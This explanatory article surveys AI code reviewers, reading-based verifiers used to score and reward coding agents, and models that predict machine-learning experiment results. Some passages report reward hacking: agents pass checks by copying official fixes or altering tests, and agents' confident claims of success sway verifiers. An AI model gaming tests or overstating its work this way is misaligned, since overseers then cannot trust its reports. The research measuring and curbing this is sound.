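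Permission to run code doesn't ensure a good review. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 AI-written patches for Django. The models could read the repository and write and run their own tests. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. The researchers varied the models' effort setting, which controls how much work they do before answering.

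| Model | Wrong patches approved at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at each effort level. At low effort, it approved 18 patches without any reasoning. At medium and high effort, it typically ran tests twice per review.

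Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of Django patches that pass the original tests are wrong. At that rate, about 9% of the patches that Opus approved at medium effort would be wrong. This is a useful reduction for about nine cents a review, but many wrong patches would still be approved.

The reviewers may have been better than these figures suggest. A model that checked the bug reports judged that 32 of the 55 wrong patches had failed a test of behaviour the report may not have required. It judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six patches, and the reviewers did best on those six in every setting.

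Opus also recalled many of the official fixes, which are public. When it seemed to base its verdict on memory, it approved 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. Recalling the right fix may have caused it to miss flaws in the patch, but it may also have relied on memory more often when the patch was hard to judge.

### AI review at OpenAI

By October 2025, OpenAI's AI code reviewer was checking more than 100,000 code changes a day for outside users, as well as every change in the company's own repositories. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI built it. Earlier AI reviewers often saw only the changed lines. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the full repository and run code. OpenAI added both abilities together and did not report how much each one helped.

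The developers deliberately accepted more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment that is 60% likely to be right saves a net 24 minutes on average (36 − 10 − 2). One that is 10% likely to be right loses 8.5 minutes on average (6 − 10 − 4.5), so the reviewer should leave it out. More false alarms are acceptable in an automatic check used during training, since no person has to read them.

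Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on AI-written code. But the figures don't account for bugs the reviewer missed. The same model writes and reviews the Codex changes, so it may overlook its own mistakes.

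Authors may also ignore comments that are right. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of investigation that it was right. She also said some people had begun to rely on the reviewer to verify code, and might treat its approval as proof that the code was safe to release.

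## Reading in place of tests when training coding agents

Developers can also use a model's verdict on a patch to train the agent that wrote it. Coding agents usually learn from test results, and running the tests requires a working copy of each project with the right library versions. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that preparing one copy takes a person about seven minutes, even with a language model's help. Some projects have few tests or none. Tests also give every passing patch the same reward, even if some are much better than others.

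A *verifier* is a model or program that scores an agent's work. A reading verifier scores a patch without running it. Developers can use the scores to choose which of several attempts to submit, or as rewards in reinforcement learning. A verifier that is good enough for choosing between attempts may still be a bad source of rewards.

### Choosing the best of several attempts

In April 2025, Jain, Singh and colleagues compared test-based and reading verifiers on SWE-bench Verified in *R2E-Gym*. Their agent solved 34.4% of the tasks with a single attempt. When it made 26 attempts at each task, at least one was right for 64.4% of the tasks, which is the highest score that any method of choosing among the attempts could have reached.

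For the test-based verifier, a second model wrote new tests for each bug report. A patch scored one point for each new test it passed, but only if no other attempt passed more of the project's existing tests. The reading verifier was a smaller model trained on 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful. It read the bug report, the agent's trajectory and final patch, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

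Both verifiers helped, but more attempts soon stopped making much difference. The share of tasks solved levelled off at 43.7% when choosing by tests and 42.8% when choosing by reading. Using both solved 51.0%.

The combined method first keeps only the patches with the highest reading scores. It then adds each remaining patch's reading score, which is between 0 and 1, to the number of new tests the patch passes, so reading only breaks ties at this stage. For example, if three patches pass 8, 8 and 7 tests and have reading scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95, their totals are 8.3, 8.9 and 7.95, and the second patch wins.

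Ties are common because many of the automatically written tests are uninformative. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the best correct and best incorrect patches. Many tests did not reproduce the bug or failed on the correct fix. For a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one. Discarding patches with low reading scores gives some protection against such tests. Without this step, the combined method solved 49.8% of the tasks.

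The reading verifier's weakness was that the agent's description of its work could sway it. In one case, it approved a wrong patch for SymPy, a mathematics library. Jain and colleagues measured which passages received the most attention inside the model, a rough guide to what influenced its answer. The two passages were the agent's announcement that the fix worked and its closing list of achievements, both of which an agent can write even when the patch is wrong.

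The researchers also trained verifiers that saw less of each attempt:

| What the verifier read | Correct verdicts | Tasks solved by choosing among 26 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, but the table only partly supports this. Removing the thoughts accounts for most of the fall in correct verdicts but only about a quarter of the fall in tasks solved. The rest of the trajectory includes the code the agent looked at and the output of the tests it ran, which are better evidence than the agent's opinion of its own work.

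### Why rewards demand more of a verifier

When a verifier chooses one attempt, only the highest score matters. In reinforcement learning, every score affects what the agent learns. A common method has the agent attempt the same task several times and calculates an *advantage* for each attempt:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes the agent more likely to repeat attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat those with a negative one. Suppose two verifiers score the same four attempts:

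| Attempt | Verifier X | Verifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Both verifiers would select the same correct patch for submission. But Verifier Y's scores average 0.65, so using them as rewards in training would discourage one of the correct attempts and encourage both wrong ones.

The two uses also differ when every attempt is wrong. A verifier that only chooses among the attempts can do no harm, because none of them is correct. In training, tests would give all the attempts the same reward, so the agent would learn nothing from the task. A reading verifier would probably give them slightly different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify those differences. The agent would then learn to imitate the attempt that looked most convincing, which helps if that attempt came closest to a solution but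 does harm if the agent merely described it better.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found a large difference of this kind between two verifiers. Choosing with the first raised an agent's score by 4.7 percentage points, and choosing with the second raised it by 4.5. But the first verifier's AUC was 0.095 higher, so it correctly ordered about 95 more of every 1,000 good-bad pairs. It was also three times better calibrated. The agent improved steadily when the first verifier supplied the rewards, but training with the second became unstable and eventually collapsed.

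It isn't clear which difference caused the collapse. Both verifiers were trained on 20,000 examples, but the better one's examples came from several agents and task collections, with two successes for every failure, while the other's came from one outside model and one task collection, with four failures for every success.

Shum and colleagues argue that AUC and calibration both matter. They reason that if an attempt's score equals its true chance of being right, rewarding the score has the same effect on average as rewarding correct attempts. But their training method subtracts the average score of the group, so overrating every attempt by the same amount would not change what the agent learns. Calibration errors do harm when they differ between attempts at the same task. The AUC figure is also an imperfect guide to training, because it pools attempts from 500 tasks, while training depends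 on how well the verifier ranks attempts at the same task.

### How SWE-RM was built

After this finding, Shum and colleagues built a verifier, also called SWE-RM, to do well on all three measures. They did so in four steps:

1. They had agents attempt tasks from four collections, using two of Alibaba's Qwen coding models and Claude Sonnet 4. This produced more than 400,000 trajectories, of which about 100,000 were usable.

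2. They labelled each attempt by running tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. They dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, since the tests might have been unfair or the description incomplete.

3. They trained a model to read the full trajectory and the patch, then answer YES if the agent had solved the task or NO if it had not. The model writes no reasoning before its answer.

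4. They turned the answer into a score between 0 and 1, using the probabilities that the model gives to the two words:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

For example, if the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

With 500 training examples, the verifier's scores differed from the actual success rates by an average of 48 percentage points, about seven times as much as with 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 examples, giving the verifier more attempts to choose from sometimes led to worse choices. Each extra attempt is another chance for a bad patch to receive a very high score by mistake. Beyond 25,000 examples, the verifier's choices improved little, but its scores continued to separate right attempts from wrong ones more clearly.

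The mix of examples also mattered, and two successes for each failure worked best overall. With eight failures for each success, the average calibration error on one agent's attempts rose from 8 to 35 points. The share of tasks solved by choosing fell only from 62.0% to 60.2%, so a developer who checked only the choices would have missed most of the damage.

SWE-RM can read about 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the verifier could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and its choice among 32 attempts solved the task 67.4% of the time. With the longer limit, it could score every attempt, and its choice solved the task 74.4% of the time.

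The finished verifier had an AUC of 0.78 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.77 on attempts by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Using it to choose among 32 attempts raised Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%, and Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%.

### Training on tests, reading or both

Shum and colleagues then trained copies of a smaller Qwen model with different rewards. The combined reward started with SWE-RM's reading score, which ranged from 0 to 1. It added 1 if the patch passed the tests, subtracted 0.5 if the agent did not finish, and left the score unchanged if the agent finished but the patch failed. The reading score could therefore rank patches with the same test result, but it could not put a failing patch above a passing one.

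On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on both signals solved 54.8% of the tasks with one attempt each, compared with 51.8% for the one trained on tests alone. The agent trained on reading alone improved faster at first than the test-trained one, but its progress weakened later. The researchers attribute this to mistakes in the scores. They also tested the agents on four other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
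|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reading | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Reading only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Reading by a poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Reading alone did about as well as tests alone, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers report that the poorly calibrated verifier, which had learned from only 5,000 examples, was about as good as SWE-RM at choosing attempts, but the agent trained using it solved far fewer tasks than the one trained using SWE-RM.

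A combined signal doesn't require a separate verifier. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu and Zhao, 2026), the agent being trained compared its own attempts at a task when those attempts had the same test result. The preferred attempts earned a bonus too small to lift a failed attempt above a successful one. This improved the results of two Qwen models on two benchmarks.

Reading can also reveal whether an agent got a patch to pass by copying the original fix from the internet or altering the tests, which the test result alone would not show. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) kept tests as the main reward for tasks like those in SWE-bench. The team removed tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and monitored trajectories for cheating. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the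 share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

### Verifiers that never see the agent's steps

SWE-RM reads the agent's whole trajectory. The verifier in *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead reads the final patch and the developers' correct fix, and explores the repository. It first writes two to four questions, such as where the change should take effect or what else it might break. Copies of the model then search and read files for answers, without running any of the project's code. The verifier scores the patch using what they found.

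For example, a patch for Matplotlib, a plotting library, corrected the colour of a label differently from the official fix and passed the tests. The verifier from Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) gave it a score of 0.035. Dockerless gave it 0.996, having found that it changed both the horizontal and vertical axes as required.

On 500 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, Dockerless had an AUC of 0.81. The AUC was 0.67 for the Together AI verifier, which was not designed to use the correct fix, and 0.76 for GPT-5.4, which received the fix but had no special training. Exploring the repository contributed only a small part of Dockerless's lead, because its AUC was still 0.78 when it asked no questions.

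Zeng and colleagues used Dockerless to train an agent in two stages. They first had it pick the best 4,000 of 16,000 attempts and trained the agent to imitate them. They then applied reinforcement learning, with either Dockerless or tests supplying the reward:

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (Qwen3.5-9B) | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
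| After imitating attempts picked by Dockerless | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Then rewarded by Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Then rewarded by tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |
| Then rewarded by the Together AI verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |

The final scores for Dockerless and tests are close partly because both agents had already completed the same first stage of training. Reinforcement learning with Dockerless then changed scores on the three benchmarks by +1.4, +2.3 and −0.1 points, compared with +1.8, +3.6 and +0.4 with tests. This stage lasted only 50 steps, so the results don't show whether the gap would grow with longer training. The agent trained on tests also practised in a full copy of each project, while the one trained on Dockerless practised without the project's libraries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

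The first stage gives stronger evidence for reading. Training the agent on attempts picked by Dockerless worked about as well as training it on attempts made in full copies of the projects, and better than training it on 4,000 picked at random. But on Rust and C, agents trained on attempts from full copies scored higher, by 7.0 and 13.3 points. Zeng and colleagues suggest that compiler errors, which appear only when someone builds the project, explain the difference, though two languages are too few to be sure.

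Dockerless mainly saves the work of preparing the projects. Checking an attempt took at most three minutes on average, whichever reward was used, while making the attempt took about 38 minutes.

R4P, which Xu and colleagues released in October 2025, reads only the bug report and four proposed patches, reasons about them in writing, and names the ones it considers correct. Comparing patches can expose a mistake that is easy to miss in a single patch. For example, one patch might read a value that doesn't always exist, while another handles the case where it is missing. When models judged patches one at a time, they approved too many wrong ones.

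R4P learned to judge patches in groups of four through reinforcement learning, and its reward was the share of the four verdicts it got right. On 1,340 patches from SWE-bench Verified, about half of them correct, it judged 72.2% correctly, close to OpenAI's o3 (71.5%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (72.7%). It got all four verdicts right in 41.8% of the groups, compared with 34.6% for Gemini.

The researchers then used R4P as the only source of rewards for Mini-SE, an agent that could search and edit code but not run it. Mini-SE's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10 points to 26.2%. Using R4P to choose among 16 attempts raised it to 32.8%.

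Together AI had trained an agent from the same starting model, Qwen3-32B, on tasks from the same collection, but with tests as the reward. Its score rose from 23% to 42.2%, and to 59% when both tests and reading were used to choose among 16 attempts. However, this agent could run code while it worked, so it could find and fix its own mistakes. The 16-point gap between the two agents (26.2% and 42.2%) therefore reflects their tools as well as their rewards.

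### How much of this depends on execution

Two facts complicate the claim that reading can compete with tests. Each of these verifiers learned from labels that came from running tests, and some also read the output of tests that the agent ran:

| Study | Tests supplied the training labels | Verifier reads the agent's test output | Verifier needs a correct fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
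| Shum and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

Seeing the agent's test output is an advantage, but probably a limited one, because Lin and colleagues found that bad patches usually pass the agent's own tests too. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a newer verifier on full trajectories and tested it on more than 43,000 attempts. It was right 78% of the time, while approving every attempt would have been right 66% of the time. It rejected 15% of the successful attempts and approved 36% of the failed ones, even though it could see everything the agent had seen. They have not yet tried it as a source of rewards.

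Verifiers that read trajectories may also depend on the behavior of the agents whose trajectories they were trained on. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) found that verifiers trained to judge unfinished attempts can become less reliable when the agent or its tools change. Training an agent also changes its behavior, so the same problem could arise there.

The verifiers in these experiments score a finished attempt, and training applies that score to every step in it. None of the experiments tests MONA, in which a reviewer judges each step before its consequences are known. They show how well a model can replace tests at the end of a task, which is easier than predicting the value of a step near the beginning.

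The dependence on test labels is harder to avoid, but developers don't need new labels for every task. Dockerless learned from about 3,700 labelled bug reports, then supplied rewards for a different collection. R4P did the same with patches for SWE-Gym tasks. A limited supply of good tests could therefore help train agents on many projects that have none. The experiments don't show how well this would work, because the researchers evaluated the resulting agents on projects with tests, and projects without tests may differ in other ways.

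A verifier can also learn the tests' mistakes. Shum and colleagues hope that a large and varied set of examples will cancel out random errors in the labels, but this would not correct an error that most tests share, such as never checking how a patch affects the rest of the program. A verifier trained on those labels would learn to approve patches that break other parts of the program, and an agent trained on its scores would learn to write them. If the final benchmark had the same gap, the agent's score would not show the problem.

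## Predicting an experiment's result before running it

Running a project's tests takes hours at most, but a machine learning experiment can occupy expensive computers for days. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues point out in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) that AI agents can now propose far more of these experiments than anyone can afford to run. A reviewer who could predict the results would save much of that cost. But the result depends on data the reviewer usually hasn't seen, and partly on chance, because training the same model twice can give different scores.

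### Three kinds of prediction

A reviewer might have to pick the better of two ideas, predict whether a change will raise or lower a score, or predict by how much. Being good at one of these doesn't guarantee being good at the others. Suppose three forecasters predict how three changes will affect the accuracy of a program that recognises dog breeds, in percentage points:

| Change | Actual effect | Forecaster X | Forecaster Y | Forecaster Z |
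|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a larger model | +6 | +0.3 | +2 | +9 |
| Add training images | +2 | +0.2 | +3 | +5 |
| Shrink the images | −1 | −0.1 | −1 | +2 |

X gets every direction and every comparison right, but it predicts such small effects that none of the changes seems worth making. Y also gets every direction right and has the smallest average error, but it would add training images instead of using a larger model, and so miss out on 4 points. Z ranks the changes perfectly, but it would wrongly recommend shrinking the images if asked about that change alone.

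Picking the best of several ideas is harder than picking the better of two. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 compare AI-written solutions to machine learning tasks. It picked the better of two solutions 61.3% of the time, but the best of five only 31.1% (guessing would give 20%).

### Predicting the effect of a change

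In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues published *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They used eight tasks, such as predicting taxi fares or identifying the author of a passage, from MLE-bench, a collection of past machine learning competitions. Each task started from a working program with a middling score. A model proposed four changes and implemented each one, then proposed two further changes to each of the four new programs. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each did this for every task, which produced 288 ideas. The researchers left out 19 because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction.

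For example, one program for identifying authors had an error score of 0.432. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions, which reduced the error to 0.361.

Five models then predicted the new score for each idea without running anything. They were given the task, the full program and its score, the idea, and the exact code change. Because the tasks use different units, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. A change of +1σ is an improvement about as large as the typical spread of those changes.

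| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

*R²* measures how closely the predicted and actual changes follow a straight line, from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (every point is on the line). An R² of 0.49 means the line accounts for about half of the variation. The slope is how much the predicted change rises, on average, when the actual change is 1σ larger.

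Prediction accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for experiments on detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for experiments on identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves.

Some large effects were easy to foresee. In a task to predict whether strangers on the internet would grant a request for a free pizza, Fable 5.1 proposed using a data column with the giver's username, where a name shows that somebody gave the pizza. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96σ, close to the actual 2.75σ, but Kimi K3 predicted a decline. Opus 5.5 also made mistakes, such as expecting a tenfold increase in one setting of the dog breed program to lower the score by 1.29σ, when it raised the score by 1σ.

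### What the 82% means

Bansal and colleagues wanted results in both directions, so in half of the cases they asked for changes that would worsen the score. The proposals had to look like changes a competent researcher might suggest in good faith, and they were not allowed to hint at the expected direction.

The models' ideas often moved the score in the wrong direction. When the models tried to improve the score, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. When they tried to worsen it, the score rose in 15%, 15% and 27% of cases, respectively.

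These figures are a better baseline for the 82% than a coin flip. About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so someone who always predicted no improvement would have been right about 57% of the time. Someone who knew only what the proposer intended and assumed it would succeed would have been right about 74% of the time. Opus 5.5 beat that by 8 percentage points, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored below it. The predictors weren't told the intention, but they might have inferred it when a change was obviously likely to do harm.

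An agent doing real research would propose only ideas that it hoped would work. If it were as good as Fable 5.1, 88% of its ideas would help, so a reviewer who was right 82% of the time would add little by predicting whether each idea would help or hurt. The reviewer would be more useful for identifying the ideas that help most. Including deliberately bad ideas probably also raised R², because a wider range of results is easier to put in order.

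### Whether the models underestimate large changes

All the slopes were below 1. For an idea that raised the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted an increase of about 1.2σ on average, and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes.

A sensible forecaster with incomplete information will also underestimate the ideas that work. Suppose half of a group of similar ideas will gain 2 points and the other half will gain nothing. A forecaster who can't tell them apart should predict 1 point for each, which is right on average but too low for every idea that works.

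An agent choosing an experiment has to estimate the actual change from the predicted one. Dividing R² by the slope estimates how much larger the actual change is, on average, when the predicted change is 1σ larger. This is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8σ, for Opus 5.5 and about 0.6σ to 0.7σ for the other four models. An agent should therefore expect somewhat smaller effects than these models predict, even though the models underestimated the changes that turned out to be large.

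### Reasoning, context and self-preference

More reasoning helped the three strongest models but made little difference to the other two. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra.

The same three models did worse when they saw only the description of an idea, without the code change. Adding a summary of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but Opus 5.5 clearly did better with all the information than with the description alone.

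Bansal and colleagues also checked whether models were too optimistic about their own ideas. Models' predictions for their own ideas differed from other models' predictions for the same ideas by only 0.01σ, with an uncertainty range of −0.06σ to +0.08σ. In a separate test, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implemented the same 66 ideas. For 58 of them, the two models' results were within 0.25σ of each other, so the result usually depended on the idea rather than on which model wrote the code.

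The experiments were small, limited to 15 minutes each, and the researchers ran each idea only once. Some of the measured changes may be due to chance, so even a perfect predictor might not have reached an R² of 1.

### How much the top-ranked idea gains

An agent with ten ideas and time to run one will probably run the idea with the highest predicted score. Bansal and colleagues state that, under a simple Gaussian model, this idea achieves on average √R² of the best idea's gain. The model assumes that predicted and actual changes each follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, and that the points on a graph of one against the other scatter evenly around a straight line. The *correlation* between them, r, is then the square root of R², provided that higher predictions go with better results. The rule follows in five steps:

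1. Express every prediction as its distance from the average prediction, in standard deviations of the predictions. Do the same for the actual changes. This doesn't affect the order of the ideas.

2. On this scale, the expected result of an idea is r times its prediction. If r is 0.7, an idea with a prediction 2 standard deviations above average will have a result 1.4 above average, on average.

3. The highest of several predictions will be some distance *m* above average. For ten ideas, *m* is about 1.54 standard deviations.

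4. The actual changes follow the same bell-shaped curve on this scale, so the best of the ten results will also be 1.54 above average, on average.

5. By step 2, the idea with the highest prediction has an expected result of r × *m*, while the best idea has an expected result of *m*. Dividing one by the other leaves r, which is √R².

For Opus 5.5, √0.49 is 0.7, so the idea it rates highest out of ten would be about 1.08 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.54 for the best idea. That is 70% of the best idea's gain. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would get shares of 64% and 62%, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would get only 42% and 36%.

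These shares measure gains over the average idea, not over the current score. Suppose the average idea lowers the score by 1 point and the best raises it by 3. The best idea is then 4 points above average. An agent that gets 70% of that 4-point gap ends up 2.8 points above the average idea, which raises the current score by 1.8 points.

The overall R² is also only a rough guide, because an agent normally compares ideas for one task. By the same formula, Opus 5.5 would get 97% of the best idea's gain on toxic comments but 62% on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra would get 14% on leaves. Real results also don't fit the bell-shaped curve exactly, because most of the ideas had little effect and a few had a large effect.

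### Choosing between published ideas

Earlier results were less encouraging. In June 2025, Wen, Si and colleagues released *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of methods that an earlier paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Models read a summary of each method, without results, and predicted which had done better on most of that paper's benchmarks. At least one method in each of the 1,585 test pairs was newer than the models' training data.

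GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the pairs right, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well or slightly better. Letting the models search for earlier papers didn't help much. Training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and combining it with a system that found and summarised related papers raised accuracy to 77%. Training the model to write out its reasoning first gave only 48%, probably because much of the reasoning it learned from was unsound.

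Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing. They judged 45 pairs, five researchers to a pair, each on a topic they knew, and spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority verdict was right for 22 of the pairs (48.9%). The most accurate expert on each topic was right 60.0% of the time, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts using the same pairs, so some may just have been lucky. The trained system was right for 29 pairs (64.4%), a lead of only seven pairs over the majority verdict.

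The system was also right about 21 of 33 unpublished ideas (63.6%). Human researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar results with a much smaller model. They took pairs of methods from public leaderboards and asked models which had done better on a particular benchmark. GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time, while a model with 8 billion parameters was right 77.1% of the time after training. A version trained to explain its choices reached 71.35%, so a reviewer who wanted reasons would have to accept slightly less accurate verdicts.

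### Why the 2025 and 2026 results differ

The 52% in 2025 and the 82% in 2026 come from very different tests. Wen and colleagues showed the models each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%. If GPT-4.1 answered consistently on 80% of the pairs, for example, its 52% score would mean it was right on about 65% of those. The experts did not have to give consistent answers across both orders.

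The questions also differed. Wen and colleagues' models read summaries of two methods that researchers had considered worth publishing or comparing. Bansal and colleagues' models read a complete program, its current score and the exact change, and about half of the changes were intended to be harmful. Noticing that a change is harmful is easier than choosing between two reasonable methods.

The models have also improved, but the studies in between suggest that this explains only part of the difference. Zheng and colleagues gave models the full code and a report on the data for 18,438 pairs of AI-written solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. When the researchers varied what the model could read, accuracy was 56.7% with code alone and 61.3% with the report, so facts about the data helped.

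When Zheng and colleagues ran the solutions and chose between them by their scores on data held back from training, they picked the one that did better on the final test only 72.2% of the time. That was 22.2 percentage points better than guessing. Reading the solutions took seconds instead of hours of computing and was 11.5 points better than guessing, about half the improvement from running them.

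Even this limited accuracy can help an agent. Foster and colleagues had a research agent write 15 candidate programs at each step, and a model read them and chose which one to run. They asked the model to compare programs because they had found models unreliable at predicting exact scores. Over 24 hours, the agent's average score was 0.711, compared with 0.684 when the programs were chosen at random. Running all 15 and taking the best each time would have given 0.748, ignoring the extra computing time. Choosing by reading achieved about 40% of that improvement over random choice. When the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing, the score rose to 0.729.

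### Learning from earlier experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested models without giving them records of similar experiments, which a research team usually has. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, studied how much such records help. They collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which had used about 172,000 H100 GPU-hours. Claude Opus 5 then predicted the results of experiments it had not seen.

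They measured accuracy with *Spearman correlation*, which compares the predicted ranking of the experiments with the actual ranking. It is 1 if the rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. As a baseline, they used a simple statistical method that averages the results of the most similar recorded experiments.

| Type of experiment | Opus 5 without records | Simple method with records | Opus 5 with records |
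|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small OLMo 3 model | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a model maths from a stronger model's answers | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Making a model produce text faster | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Much of the difficulty comes from missing facts, not weak reasoning. On average, records raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.77, and the simple method beat Opus 5 without records in four of the five cases. On the OLMo 3 experiments, Opus 5 scored 0.89 with records and low reasoning effort, but at most 0.65 without records at any effort setting. The weakest of 13 models with records also did better than the strongest without them.

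Records from other projects helped less. For five language models trained in different ways, these records raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. They can also produce wrong predictions. Switching to versions of the Muon training method had improved results in most of the recorded projects, so the simple method predicted a gain for another model, Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the Muon variant tested made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the result almost exactly without any records.

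Wang and colleagues also simulated a project in which Opus 5 could choose 24 experiments over eight rounds. Starting with records from the same project increased the best improvement it found by 15.8%, while starting with records from other projects increased it by 11.6%.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how close models' predictions of experiment scores came to the best possible predictions. They used 1,173 experiments that AI systems and human experts had designed while working on four research tasks. For each experiment, the models saw the earlier experiments from the same project, with their scores, and predicted its score.

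The researchers divided each prediction error by the average size of the change from one earlier score to the next. For example, if the earlier scores were 70, 72, 71 and 74, the changes were 2, 1 and 3, which average 2. Predicting 75 when the result is 76 would then give a scaled error of 0.5. The researchers capped scaled errors at 2.

Always predicting the previous score would have given an average error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far would have given 0.561. To see how much of the error was due to chance, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each. They estimated that even someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. The remaining gap may be smaller than it looks, because the 0.211 estimate leaves out differences in how a programmer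 might implement the same description.

### Using predictions as a reward

Developers can also use predicted results as an approval reward when training a model to propose experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3.8-27B this way. Qwen proposed changes to how other language models were trained, and GPT-6 Sol used 100 records of real experiments to predict how much each change would help. The researchers estimate that using real results instead would require 25,600 experiments and more than a million hours of computing for a typical training run.

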